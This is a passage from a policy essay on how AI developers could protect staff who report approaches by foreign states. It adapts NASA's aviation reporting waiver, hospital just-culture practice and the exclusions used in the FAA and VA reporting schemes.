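More recent totals are much less informative about the waiver. In its 2025 filing, NASA estimated that ASRS would receive up to 126,000 reports a year, with airlines forwarding 107,100 from their own programmes and people sending only 18,900 directly to NASA. About 85% of today's reports are therefore copies, so the current total shouldn't be used to show that the waiver works. The number of direct reports is also lower than the total for 1997, but this doesn't necessarily mean that pilots trust NASA less, since a pilot who has already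 reported to the airline has little reason to report again.

The period from 1979 to the late 1990s is therefore the most informative, but the mix of reporters changed greatly over those years. The table combines Eisenbraun's percentages for the late 1970s with the March 1996 count in *Bill Reynard A Lawyer for All Seasons*, an issue of NASA's ASRS newsletter.

| Reporters | Reports a month, late 1970s | Reports in March 1996 |
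| --- | --- | --- |
| Pilots | about 220 | 2,452 |
| Air traffic controllers | about 205 | 83 |

Pilots' reports rose about elevenfold. Some of the increase must be duplication, as Eisenbraun predicted in 1980, because one report used to protect a whole crew, but after 1979 each member had to file their own. Duplication could only double or triple the count, though. Air traffic also grew, and more pilots presumably heard about the system. Narrowing the waiver at least didn't stop pilots from reporting, and restricting it to those who filed may have encouraged them.

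Controllers' reports fell by more than half. John Leyden, who led the controllers' union, had warned in 1979 that controllers would hesitate to write candid reports that implicated colleagues or pilots. Under the original waiver, a controller who reported a pilot's mistake also protected the pilot, but the compromise ended that protection. The drop fits Leyden's warning, but it may also reflect the events of 1981, when the government dismissed more than 11,000 controllers for striking and their union collapsed. The comparison also relies on a single month's count, which is weak evidence.

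ASRS has never operated without a waiver, so nobody knows what Bond's original plan would have done. But pilots seem to have stopped reporting near misses when they lost their immunity altogether, and they kept reporting to NASA when the FAA only reduced it. A developer can probably attach conditions to a waiver without making it ineffective, but offering no waiver would be much riskier.

Bond's objection deserves more weight at an AI developer than it did in aviation. If the waiver let 37 airline pilots avoid suspension, most had probably made ordinary mistakes and would fly more carefully afterwards. A developer might use its waiver only once or twice a year, but one of the employees it protected might have helped a foreign state learn how to train an advanced model. Colleagues who followed the rules would have reason to resent that protection. The argument for the waiver is that without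 it the company might not have found out, and the employee might still be helping that state.

### What AI staff fear, and who could protect them

The FAA can waive the penalties that pilots fear most, but no single party can do the same for AI staff. The next table lists the main losses these staff may fear and who could promise that a report won't lead to each one.

| Feared loss | Who could make the promise |
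| --- | --- |
| Dismissal | The employer |
| Loss of access to a model or project | The employer, unless the government restricts access |
| Stalled promotion | The employer |
| Immigration trouble | The government, though the employer controls its own sponsorship |
| Prosecution | Prosecutors |
| Harm to relatives | Nobody at the company or in the employee's own government |

The simplest promise is that the company won't dismiss anyone because of a report, or because of an honest mistake that the person reported in time. The company can write this into its contracts. The promise matters especially to employees on work visas, who could also lose the right to stay in the country if they lost their jobs.

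The company has to be more careful about what it promises on access. If a foreign client has sent an employee a document that may have infected their laptop, the security team needs to disconnect the laptop within the hour. If the company had promised never to restrict a reporter's access, it would have to break that promise in the first serious case. It could instead promise that any restriction will be a precaution, with full pay and a review within, say, two weeks, and that it will restore access unless it has a reason other than the fact that the employee reported. Staff would still notice when a colleague couldn't open a project, so to hide these restrictions the company might have to restrict people's access fairly often for routine reasons.

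A promise that reporting won't affect promotion is very hard to enforce, because a manager with vague doubts about someone can choose another candidate and give a good reason. Secrecy works better than a waiver here, because managers can't hold a report against someone if they never hear about it.

An employer cannot waive prosecution. It can promise not to volunteer a report to prosecutors, but it would have to hand the report over if a court ordered it. Aviation's schemes have the same limit. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department, and national criminal law overrides the European protections. A developer that wanted to offer more would have to persuade the Justice Department to say in advance how it would treat employees who came forward early. Even a statement that prosecutors would count an early report in the employee's favour would help.

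If a foreign state threatens an employee's relatives, the company should not claim that it can keep them safe, because the state will not sign an agreement to leave them alone. The company can keep the report secret and ask the employee before it takes any step that the foreign officials might notice.

### A loss that no employer could waive

An employer may have little control over access, as a US government directive showed in June 2026. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get an export licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, two of its most advanced models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said this included its own foreign-national employees, even those in the United States. The company couldn't block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched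 both models off for all customers. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government (2026) that the department sent the letter.

The employees had done nothing to cause this. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It thought the order was a mistake but had to obey it. On June 26 the Commerce Department exempted Anthropic's foreign-national staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fortune (2026) reported the next day that Anthropic had restored access to Fable worldwide. The order had applied to the staff for 14 days for Mythos 5 and 18 days for Fable 5.

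The order had nothing to do with reports of foreign approaches. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, written by lawyers for Just Security, notes that the Commerce Department fairly often sends private letters imposing licence requirements, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The order shows only that a developer can't guarantee that a reporter will keep their access, although it can promise not to cut anyone's access because of a report.

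A more ordinary export rule could affect reporters directly. Under US law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that the employer may need a licence to do so. The application includes the person's résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere. Until the government decides, the employer must keep the person away from the controlled work. Most AI staff will never need such a licence, but the article recommends that developers vet people in sensitive roles. Under some of the existing rules it offers as models, vetters check for regular travel to certain countries and continuing contact with those countries' agents.

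This creates a problem for the researcher whose parents two officials visited. The researcher didn't seek the contact and reported it honestly, but the report describes the kind of foreign connection that vetting is meant to find. It isn't clear that a developer would have to mention the visit in a licence application, but the researcher can't rule it out. The researcher has some reason to worry, since the same article cites a report in The Information that administration officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at US developers from the most advanced models.

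The Commerce Department could reduce this fear by adopting the reasoning of the FAA, which treats a report as evidence of a constructive attitude. The department could announce that it will treat a prompt report of a foreign approach as a reason to trust the applicant. Until it does, the company should tell researchers about this risk before they report.

### Adapting the promises for a developer

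A ban on using a report against the person who filed it is harder to keep inside a company than at NASA. The FAA never sees the reports NASA collects, so it rarely has a chance to use information derived from them. A developer's security team has to act on what the employee says, and in doing so may find payments, messages and download records that would justify dismissal. The ombudsperson could ask the team to make a dated record of what it already knew when the report arrived. The ban would then cover whatever the team found by following up the report. The record would also help the company if it had discovered the matter first.

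The developer should copy the 1979 waiver rather than the 1976 one, under which the FAA closed its investigation as soon as it learned that a report existed. An employer has to keep investigating because it needs to know what the foreign client received. The employee who wrote market reports for a front company should expect a full investigation and perhaps a note on file, but not dismissal.

A 10-day deadline suits an altitude mistake, which happens at a known minute, but not a paid consultancy that turned sinister over several months. If the company borrowed the FAA's phrase about when a person "should have been aware", a suspicious manager could argue that the 10 days began with the first payment. The company could instead count from the client's first request for something confidential, which both sides can usually find in the messages.

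A late report is more useful to an AI developer than to the FAA, because a front company will keep asking for documents, while a pilot's mistake is already over. If employees lose all protection after 10 days, they have no more reason to report on day 12 than a year later. A better rule might waive all penalties for reports made in the first 10 days, and after that promise a written warning or a lost bonus instead of dismissal. Some employees would still wait, but they would always have something to gain by reporting.

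The company would also have to decide whether the waiver still applies once its security team has discovered the payments. The FAA's waiver still applies after a violation has been discovered. The company has good reason to keep its own waiver in force until someone confronts the employee, because employees can't know what the security team has found, and few would rely on a promise that might already have expired.

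The company also has to decide whether the waiver covers colleagues. Suppose two friends wrote for the same consultancy and one wants to report it. If the waiver covers only the person who files, that friend has to expose the other, which may be enough to keep both quiet. If it covers everyone involved, the other friend can do nothing and still escape punishment. The company could give the other friend a separate 10 days to come forward, starting when the ombudsperson contacts them. That would be risky if the other friend were working for the foreign state willingly, so the security team would need the right to object.

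Finally, a limit on repeated use of the waiver should count waived misconduct, not reports. The FAA's five-year rule works this way, since only a formal finding uses up the waiver. A well-known researcher might receive a dozen suspicious offers in a year and should be able to report them all. An employee who takes money from a second front company two years after the first has much less claim to another chance.

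## Judging the reporter's conduct: just culture in hospitals

The FAA waives a pilot's penalty only if the violation was "inadvertent and not deliberate", so someone has to decide whether it was deliberate. That is harder in a hospital, where staff often break rules on purpose but with good intentions, as when a nurse skips an identity check to let a patient sleep. Many hospitals now use just culture, an approach in which managers console people who make honest errors, coach people who have fallen into risky habits, and discipline people who are reckless. Just culture would give an AI developer a fair way to treat employees who were fooled by a foreign client, but none of its three responses suits an employee who was threatened.

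### Error, risky habits and recklessness

In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, the psychologist James Reason (1997) argued that an organisation can't stop blaming people altogether, because a few unsafe acts, such as sabotage, deserve punishment and staff would not take a blanket amnesty seriously. Staff need encouragement to report, but they also need to know which acts are unacceptable.

One of Reason's examples was British Airways, which told its crews that it would consider discipline only when someone took a risk that "no reasonably prudent employee" with the same training and experience would have taken. The number of safety reports more than tripled between 1990 and 1995, while the number that the airline rated severe or high-risk fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. Reason says the rule seems to work. But British Airways also introduced confidential questionnaires in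 1992 and monitored its flight recorders, so the rule can't explain all of the improvement.

David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who had worked in aviation safety, brought the idea to American hospitals. In *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"*, Marx (2001) defined disciplinary action as harm that an authority imposes to deter future bad conduct. On that definition, disciplining someone for a slip makes little sense, because nobody slips on purpose. By 2007, when the US government patient-safety site PSNet published the interview *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD*, he was sorting conduct into three classes.

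| Class | Hospital example | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human error | A nurse picks up the wrong vial | Console the nurse and store the vials apart |
| At-risk behaviour | A nurse who knows the patient skips an identity check | Coach the nurse and find out why people skip the check |
| Reckless behaviour | A surgeon knowingly breaks the sterile field during an operation | Discipline the surgeon |

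Conduct is reckless only if the person knew they were taking a serious and unjustifiable risk. Breaking a rule on purpose isn't enough, as two of Marx's transfusion cases show. In one, a newly hired phlebotomist draws blood from a patient who is annoyed by the bright lights. She turns them off and labels the tubes at the nurses' station instead of at the bedside, as the rules require, and labels another nurse's tube by mistake. The patient later receives the wrong blood and has a moderately severe reaction. In the other case, a technologist who dislikes the supervisor doesn't want to ask for a required second check, so the technologist forges a colleague's initials and issues the blood, which turns out to be correct.

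Both knowingly broke a rule, and only the phlebotomist's patient was harmed. Marx still considers only the technologist reckless, because the phlebotomist didn't see the danger. He also points out that if the hospital punished every deliberate violation, the phlebotomist might claim to have followed the procedure and not to know how the mistake happened. The hospital would then learn nothing about labelling at the nurses' station. Such violations are common. One US airline found that more than half its maintenance mishaps involved someone knowingly breaking company policy, mostly out of habits the mechanics didn't realise were dangerous.

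People disagree most about negligence, where someone should have noticed a risk but didn't, such as a doctor who writes 100 mg instead of 10 mg. Marx quotes the commentary to the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, which argues that people who know they may be punished for carelessness have an extra reason to take care. He disagrees, citing large falls in accidents in aviation and other industries that let people admit mistakes safely. Those industries changed much else at the same time, so this is weak evidence that leniency caused the falls. But another doctor can make the same mistake on the same form, and the hospital can only redesign the form if it learns of the first mistake.

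### One medication error, one changed fact at a time

Managers often use the substitution test to decide whether a mistake was the individual's fault or the system's. They ask whether someone else with similar training would have done the same thing. Britain's National Health Service built an early decision tree around Reason's work, and the current version is NHS England's *Being fair tool*. One member each from the patient safety and workforce teams use it together, only after an investigation has raised concerns about someone's conduct. They ask whether peers "would have acted in the same way in similar circumstances", then whether the rules were workable, whether there are signs of recklessness or intent to harm, whether the person was ill or using drugs or alcohol, and whether there were mitigating circumstances.

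Suppose a nurse on a night shift takes the wrong one of two vials with nearly identical labels. The patient gets a blood-pressure drug instead of an antibiotic, faints, and recovers by morning. Two colleagues say they once picked up the same wrong vial and noticed in time. This is human error, and the hospital should console the nurse and move the vials.

Now suppose the ward has a barcode scanner that would have caught the mistake. The nurse didn't use it because the patient was asleep with the wristband under the blanket, and everyone on the night shift does the same. Since the nurse's peers break the same rule, managers should coach the whole shift and look for a way to scan patients without waking them.

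If everyone else on the shift does scan, the nurse fails the substitution test, but managers using NHS England's tool then ask whether the nurse had the same training and a similar background to the others, and whether supervision was normal. A nurse who arrived last month from a hospital without scanners and missed the training mainly needs the training. The right response is less clear for a nurse who had the training but honestly thought that skipping one scan was harmless. Marx would coach that nurse, while NHS England leaves managers to choose among responses ranging from extra training to disciplinary action.

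Suppose instead that the nurse scanned the vial, understood the warning, and gave the drug anyway to finish the shift on time. That is reckless, and the hospital should discipline the nurse even if the patient was unharmed.

Experts disagree about how to respond if the nurse had been drinking. Reason would count it among the acts that deserve punishment, and Marx uses the drunk driver as his standard example of recklessness. Users of NHS England's guide also consider recklessness first, but a separate question about substance use directs them to the hospital's health policies. A nurse with an addiction might therefore get treatment at one hospital and be dismissed from another, though both say they have a just culture.

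If the patient dies in the first version, with the two similar vials, the nurse's conduct is still human error under just culture, because the nurse did exactly the same thing. Many people find this hard to accept. Marx calls the tendency to blame people more when the result is worse "severity bias". He found an example at Parkland Hospital in Dallas, which until about 2001 gave nurses points for medication errors.

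| What the hospital scored | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Type of error | 1 to 5 |
| How the nurse gave the drug | 2 to 6 |
| Class of drug | 1 to 6 |
| Harm to the patient | 5 for none, 15 for moderate injury, 25 for severe injury, 70 for death |

A nurse who scored more than 55 points could lose their job. The worst possible error scored 22 points if the patient was unharmed, while the most trivial one scored 74 if the patient died. A careful nurse could therefore lose their job over a trivial error if the patient died, while a drunk nurse would keep theirs if the patient was unharmed.

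One weakness of the substitution test is that it excuses behavior that is common. Marx told PSNet that doctors on their rounds probably clean their hands as required only about half the time, and that hospitals have come to accept this. A doctor who skips hand-washing would therefore pass the test, even though the patient could get an infection. A hospital can announce that it will treat a shortcut as reckless from now on, but Marx warns that staff will ignore the announcement if the hospital doesn't enforce it.

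### Why staff often don't believe the policy

American hospitals have widely adopted just culture, but there is little sign that it has changed how staff feel about admitting mistakes. Edwards (2018), in *An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety*, combined a survey of 270 hospitals with their published quality ratings and federal surveys of their staff. Of those hospitals, 211 (78%) had adopted just culture. Adoption wasn't associated with the quality ratings, and staff didn't describe their hospitals as less punitive.

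More than half the hospitals nevertheless told Edwards that just culture had a positive effect, according to HealthExec's *'Just Culture' has failed to eliminate 'culture of blame' in hospitals*. But Edwards wrote that in such a hostile environment "self-reporting would be career suicide". Physician's Weekly (2018) reports that just over half of staff in the federal survey felt their mistakes were held against them, and that only 25 of the 270 hospitals named self-reporting as one of their top three ways of finding cases for doctors to review.

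The study doesn't prove that just culture fails. Only 59 hospitals had not adopted it, which is a small comparison group, and the hospitals counted as adopters ranged from those with a full programme to those that applied a set of principles only to nurses. The study is stronger evidence that announcing a just culture achieves little than that practising one achieves little.

The latest federal figures look somewhat better. *Surveys on Patient Safety Culture (SOPS) Hospital Survey 2.0* (Tyler, Yalden and Fan, 2024) covers 445 hospitals. About 64% of answers were positive on whether hospitals treat staff fairly after mistakes, learn from the mistakes and support the people involved, according to AONL's *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*. By contrast, more than 80% of staff said they worked together as an effective team. The 64% isn't directly comparable with the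 older scores because the revised survey also asks about learning and support. Hospitals choose whether to submit their results, and AHRQ warns on its *SOPS Hospital Database* page that the data don't represent all US hospitals.

Hospitals may be doing well compared with other workplaces. ECRI's *Analysis of punitive workplace cultures across industries signals improvements are still needed* (2025) summarises a comparison of 12 industries, in which policing, aviation and emergency medical services were the most punitive towards human error, and education, research laboratories and healthcare were the least. ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, wrote the analysis with The Just Culture Company, which Marx founded and ECRI bought in 2024. The company sells just-culture training, so both organisations gain if hospitals conclude that they are too punitive and that training helps. Their claim that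 committed organisations can improve by as much as 35% in a year needs particular caution because it describes the best results, not the usual ones.

Aviation has the most successful reporting schemes in the world, yet it came out as one of the most punitive industries. That finding doesn't obviously help to sell training to hospitals. It is also compatible with what Marx told PSNet in 2007, that aviation first concentrated on making a safe haven for people who report and was slower to work on everyday accountability. Pilots who think their employer is harsh may still be willing to write to NASA because they know the employer won't see the report. An AI developer with a harsh reputation might therefore get more reports by using a trusted receiver than by introducing a new disciplinary policy.

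Staff distrust just culture partly because managers apply it unevenly. When Marx's firm asked hospital staff how to treat someone who hadn't cleaned their hands, the staff gave radically different answers for a doctor and a nurse. Marx also found that hospitals tended to take no action against a doctor if the patient was unharmed. AI developers may have the same problem if a famous researcher and a contractor both reply to the same fake consultancy. If the researcher is spoken to privately and the contractor loses access to the building, other contractors may be less willing to report approaches.

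Some people also misunderstand the policy or suspect its purpose. Edwards heard of a hospital where union leaders expected just culture to lead to more dismissals. Their fear is understandable, since a manager can use a test for recklessness to label staff reckless. At another hospital, senior leaders resisted the policy because they didn't think the clinical outcome should dictate the response, although this is a principle of just culture.

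Even a hospital that applies the policy well will have trouble showing that it does. Suppose, as an invented example, that it deals with 40 mistakes in a year, consoles or coaches 39 people in private, and dismisses one. Colleagues will hear about the dismissal and probably not much about the other 39. Reason quotes two aviation specialists who warned that disciplining a single person because of a report could stop useful reports altogether.

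Senior managers are badly placed to notice any of this. Edwards found that managers rated their hospitals' response to error about 20% higher than staff did. Health IT Answers' *Studies, Surveys and Reports* describes a later study of 371 hospitals in which executives rated all ten measures of safety culture higher than other staff did. Care aides, who have much less power, gave the lowest ratings for response to error, at 56% positive. An AI developer's executives therefore shouldn't trust their own impression that staff feel safe.

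A developer could reduce the problem by publishing example cases, such as the paid consultancy, with the decision it would reach on each. It should do this before any real case arises. Later it could add short accounts of real decisions if nobody could tell who they were about, though in a company with a few hundred researchers that condition may rule out most of them.

### What a hospital couldn't promise RaDonda Vaught

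On December 26, 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, went to get the sedative Versed for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient due for a scan. The automated drug cabinet listed Versed under its generic name, so Vaught didn't find it by typing "VE". She overrode the cabinet's restrictions, searched again, and took out vecuronium, a drug that paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. Unlike Versed, which is a liquid, vecuronium is a powder, and its cap carries a warning that it causes paralysis. Vaught mixed the powder, injected it and left, and Murphey died the next day.

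Vaught admitted the mistake to the team treating Murphey as soon as a colleague pointed out which drug she had given, and she reported it within the hospital. Vanderbilt dismissed her in early January. It should have reported the fatal error to state regulators but didn't, and the death certificate gave a natural cause. An anonymous tip brought federal inspectors to the hospital in late 2018, and their report made the case public. Vaught spoke openly to state investigators, and prosecutors used what she told them. In March 2022 a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

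The verdict falls almost exactly on the line Marx drew. Prosecutors argued that Vaught had ignored obvious warnings, which would make her reckless. Her defenders replied that nurses at Vanderbilt overrode the cabinet all the time, so that part of her conduct would pass the substitution test. It is much less clear that her peers would have missed the warning on the cap. The jury decided that she should have known the risk, not that she knowingly took it. Under Marx's approach, failing to recognize a risk is a reason not to punish someone, but in this case it was a crime under Tennessee law.

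Congress had already tried to make it safer for hospital staff to report mistakes with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. The Act lets hospitals send information about errors to approved patient safety organisations, and it generally keeps material prepared for that purpose out of lawsuits and disciplinary hearings. It also forbids a hospital to punish someone for making such a report in good faith. But the Act doesn't protect the patient's medical record or the drug cabinet's log, and it doesn't stop witnesses from saying what they saw. A judge can also release protected material for a criminal case if it contains evidence of a crime that prosecutors can't reasonably get elsewhere.

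The Act is therefore closer to a ban on using reports than to a waiver of punishment. It protects certain documents, but the hospital can still dismiss a nurse for the error and prosecutors can still bring charges. A stronger ban on using Vaught's internal report would probably have changed nothing, because the inspectors came after a tip and her colleagues already knew what had happened. To keep her out of court, prosecutors would have had to promise not to charge her.

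The American Nurses Association warned after the verdict that treating mistakes as crimes would discourage nurses from reporting them honestly. That is plausible, but it is hard to tell how much this has happened. In 2022 hospitals were also coping with the pandemic and a staff shortage, either of which could have changed how many mistakes nurses reported. The federal survey doesn't settle the question either, because its questions are about the respondent's own hospital, and a nurse who trusts the ward manager could still fear prosecution.

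The 2005 Act covers only healthcare, so an AI developer wouldn't have even that protection. It should tell employees plainly which conversations are protected and from whom, and encourage them to see their own lawyer before they speak to investigators. A lawyer would probably have advised Vaught against much of the openness that just culture is supposed to encourage.

### Judging an employee whom a client deceived

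Just culture works well for the case of the employee who wrote three market reports for an online consultancy that turned out to be a front. Suppose the employer requires permission for outside work and the employee didn't ask for it. The employee broke the rule deliberately but saw no danger in doing so, much like the phlebotomist who labelled the tubes in the wrong place. This is at-risk behaviour, so the employer should coach the employee.

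Before deciding even that, managers should ask whether the rule is workable. If permission takes three months to arrive and half the research staff take paid calls without it, the rule is bad and singling out one person would be unfair. Managers should also ask whether anyone had trained the employee to recognise fake consultancies, because a developer can hardly blame its staff for missing one if it has never shown them an example.

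The substitution test needs care here because the client was trying to look harmless. Colleagues who already know the consultancy was a front will say they would have seen through it. A fairer test would be to remove the names, mix the client's early messages with some from real consultancies, and ask a few colleagues which they would have answered. If most of them would have answered the client too, other staff could easily have been deceived in the same way.

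What the employee did after the fourth request, for details of an unreleased model's training, matters more.

| What the employee did next | How managers should class it |
| --- | --- |
| Stopped and reported | At-risk behaviour |
| Sent general remarks, wrongly believing that they were public | Error or at-risk behaviour, depending on how easy it was to check |
| Sent details known to be confidential, still believing the client was a real business | Reckless |
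| Sent the details after realising who the client was | Worse than reckless, because the employee knowingly helped a foreign state |

The company should base any discipline on the employee's choices, whether the foreign state learned a great deal or nothing. The damage should determine how the company protects itself. If the client has the training details, for example, the company may need to change its plans and limit what the employee can open. Marx makes a similar distinction between compensating a patient, which depends on the injury, and punishing a nurse, which shouldn't.

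The visit to relatives shouldn't go through the test. Two officials called on the researcher's parents, so there is no conduct by the researcher to judge. NHS England tells managers not to use its tool unless there are concerns about someone's conduct, and a developer should adopt the same restriction. An employee who is questioned about recklessness after reporting a visit will probably not report the next one.

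If the researcher waited three months to report the visit, a manager might want to judge the delay. The right comparison is with other staff who have family within reach of the same government. A colleague whose parents live in Ohio might sincerely say they would have reported it the same afternoon, but that answer wouldn't help the manager judge the delay.

### What to do about someone who acted under threat

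The employee who sent a confidential document after a stranger showed them photographs of their sister's house doesn't fit any of Marx's classes. Sending the document wasn't a slip or a careless habit, and the employee understood the risk. The only class left is recklessness, which calls for punishment, but punishing this employee would mostly teach others in the same position to keep quiet.

A sympathetic manager could find some room for leniency in the existing rules. Marx's definition of recklessness requires the risk to be unjustifiable, and he accepts that a nurse may be right to break a rule to save a patient. But that nurse breaks the rule for the patient's good, while this employee has harmed the company to protect someone outside it. NHS England's question about mitigating circumstances seems more promising, but it comes last. Managers who suspect recklessness or intent to harm stop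 at an earlier question and turn to the organisation's procedures for serious misconduct, which may include calling the police, so they might never ask about the threat.

Criminal law has a defence for this, called duress. Under the Model Penal Code, it applies if someone coerced the person with unlawful force, or the threat of it, against them or someone else, and "a person of reasonable firmness" in their situation could not have resisted. This is a kind of substitution test, but it measures how much fear an ordinary person could withstand instead of how much care they would take. Many American courts also require that the threat was immediate and that the person had no reasonable way to escape it. If someone was shown photographs of a house and nothing was said about what might happen, their defence could well fail under those stricter requirements.

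A developer can be more lenient than a court because it is deciding whether to dismiss someone, not whether to convict them. It could add duress as a fourth class and ask whether the employee reasonably believed someone would get hurt, whether they knew of a safe way to get help first, and how soon they reported. If the answers favour the employee, the developer would protect them and not punish them. It would still cut off their access to sensitive files for a while, since the stranger will probably come back.

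The question of whether the employee had a safe way to get help gives the company a reason to build a good reporting scheme before it judges anyone. An employee who could report only to a security team that shared everything with managers had little choice. If staff had an ombudsperson they trusted, the company could fairly expect a call, perhaps not before the first document but certainly before the sixth. An employee who sends a file and reports two days later should keep the job. One who keeps sending files for four months has a weaker case, although the fear may be just as real, and the company might offer a lesser penalty than dismissal to end the matter.

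There are two good objections to such a class. An employee who sold secrets willingly could claim to have been threatened, and a foreign state could supply photographs to support the story. The company can limit this risk by accepting the claim as a reason not to punish but never to restore access, so that a false claim doesn't help a spy continue. Forgiveness might also make threats more effective, because employees who expect to keep their jobs may give in sooner. That is a reason to promise the most to employees who report a threat before handing anything over, and to state in the company's written exclusions what duress doesn't cover.

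If the consultancy blackmails an employee by threatening to tell the company about past payments, the criminal law of duress would not help them, because nobody is in physical danger. But the threat works only because the employee expects to lose the job. A company that has already promised not to dismiss people who report in time has removed most of the threat.

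## Writing the exclusions

Every scheme in aviation and hospitals excludes some conduct from protection, and an employee with something to confess will check those exclusions first. Under ASRS, a pilot who broke a rule on purpose gets no waiver of penalties, and NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA with the pilot's name attached. If an AI developer copied these rules, an employee who has sent one document to a foreign state and wants to stop would risk punishment by reporting it, although the company needs that report more than almost any other.

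### What each system leaves unprotected

The table compares the ASRS exclusions with two other lists. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) governs airlines' internal reporting schemes, known as ASAP. A committee from the airline, the FAA and usually the union decides whether to accept each report. The hospital list applies to hospitals run by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and comes from the VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Glossary of Patient Safety Terms*, as it stood in 2020.

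| Conduct or event | ASRS | ASAP | VA hospitals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberate violation | No waiver | Not accepted, except in some in-flight emergencies | Outside the programme if "purposefully unsafe" |
| Recklessness | No waiver | Not accepted | Not on the list |
| Crime | No waiver, and the name goes to the authorities | Not accepted, and the FAA may use the whole report | Outside the programme |
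| Alcohol or drug abuse | Not on the list | Same as for crime | Outside the programme |
| Deliberate falsehood | Not on the list | Same as for crime | Not on the list |
| Abuse of a patient | Not on the list | Not on the list | Outside the programme |
| Accident | No waiver, and the name goes to the authorities | Not on the list | Not on the list |
| Lack of competence | No waiver | Accepted, perhaps with retraining | Not on the list |
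| Earlier violation | No waiver if the FAA found one in the previous five years | The committee may refuse a repeat of the same mistake | Not on the list |
| Conduct outside the job | Not on the list | Not accepted | Not on the list |

All three lists exclude crimes and at least some deliberate violations. So does the list for C3RS, the railway scheme that NASA runs, and the Federal Railroad Administration also excludes incidents that injure someone. NASA wrote in about 2002 that a voluntary system "usually must exclude" criminal and intentionally unsafe acts. A developer that protected someone who knowingly gave a file to a foreign state would depart from the practice of all these schemes and would need good reasons.

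The lists differ on whether they exclude events that caused harm. ASRS excludes accidents, which the National Transportation Safety Board investigates, but VA hospitals want to analyse events such as a death from the wrong drug. A developer should follow the hospitals and not exclude harmful events, because an employee usually can't know what a foreign client did with the material it received.

ASAP's exclusion for conduct outside the job makes sense for an airline, which isn't responsible for a pilot's private flying. It would be a bad rule for reporting foreign approaches, which often come through paid evening work, conferences and dating apps. An AI developer that copied it would turn away an employee who had written market reports for a front company.

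### Losing the waiver or losing secrecy

An exclusion can simply remove the waiver. A pilot who deliberately flies too low to show a passenger the view and then reports it is in the same position as one who files too late. The FAA can't use the report, but it can act on a complaint from someone on the ground.

The FAA's circular also removes the confidentiality and the ban on use for reports of crimes and accidents. NASA sends accident reports, with the reporter's name, to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA. According to Eisenbraun, crime and accident reports are the only ones that leave NASA with the reporter's identity.

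In the invented example of a 30-day suspension and a 1 in 20 chance of discovery, a pilot who loses the waiver has no selfish reason to report. If NASA also passed on the pilot's name, the pilot would have a strong reason not to report, because reporting would raise the average penalty from 1.5 days to about 30.

ASAP has an intermediate version. If the committee rejects a report because the employee was reckless or broke a rule deliberately, the committee's FAA member tells investigators when and where the event happened and what the employee seems to have done wrong. Investigators can work from those details, but neither they nor the airline can use the report itself or the committee's interviews.

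The FAA treats the "Big Five" (crime, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol and deliberate falsehood) much more severely. It may use everything the employee wrote or told the committee, and it may call the police. The airline may use the report to discipline the employee. A report need only "appear to involve possible criminal activity" to start this process. If the investigation finds that the event involved none of the five, the report goes back to the committee, which accepts it if nothing else rules it out, but by then investigators have read the whole account. The FAA acknowledges that employees in new programmes may worry about what happens to reports the committee excludes.

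### How courts read one phrase

Pilots often can't tell in advance whether an exclusion applies to them. The FAA's waiver requires that a violation be "inadvertent and not deliberate", and pilots have had to go to court to find out what that means.

On July 31, 1979, Captain Lowell Ferguson's Western Airlines flight landed at Buffalo, Wyoming, instead of Sheridan. Ferguson had more than 12,000 hours of experience and no previous violations, but the FAA imposed a 60-day suspension. Everyone agreed that the landing was not deliberate, but in *Ferguson v. National Transportation Safety Board* (1982) the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit refused the waiver because it decided that the landing was not inadvertent either. Ferguson had chosen not to study the chart properly, not to identify the airport by radio and to let the first officer land.

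The court compared two ways of spilling coffee. Someone who turns suddenly and knocks over a cup has acted inadvertently, but someone who puts the cup on the very edge of a table and it falls has not, even if they didn't want it to fall, because they chose where to put it.

Ferguson also had a textual argument, because the 1975 and 1976 circulars had excluded reckless conduct by name and the 1979 circular did not. The court decided that recklessness was still excluded, partly because the FAA had listed it in a separate notice. A pilot who had read only the circular could easily have missed that exclusion.

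In September 2011 Richard Boeta flew a small jet from Texas to Florida through airspace where aircraft fly closer together than usual and operators need special permission. The company that held the permission had given it up four months earlier without telling him. Boeta reported the flight to NASA within 10 days but still got a 60-day suspension. The National Transportation Safety Board upheld it, reasoning that Boeta "chose not to check" the aircraft's status. Almost five years after the flight, the Fifth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Boeta v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2016). It found that Boeta had no duty to check the papers before every flight, and that whether an omission is inadvertent depends on its exact details.

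A legal article in Rotor & Wing International describes applying the phrase as potentially "daunting". Pilots can tolerate the uncertainty because they lose only the waiver if they guess wrong, so a pilot who isn't sure should file anyway. An employee whose name might go to prosecutors can't reason that way and will probably stay silent unless the answer is obvious. Exclusions therefore need to be clearer when the consequences for the reporter are more serious.

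A developer should therefore base its exclusions on facts the employee already knows, such as whether they sent a file, what was in it, when the client first asked for something confidential, and whether anyone at the company has questioned them. Exclusions shouldn't depend on whether a prosecutor would call the conduct a crime, whether a manager would call it reckless, or how much damage it did, which the employee doesn't know. Someone who has just seen photographs of their sister's house should be able to tell within a few minutes, without a lawyer, whether an exclusion applies to them.

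### The four cases under the ASRS text

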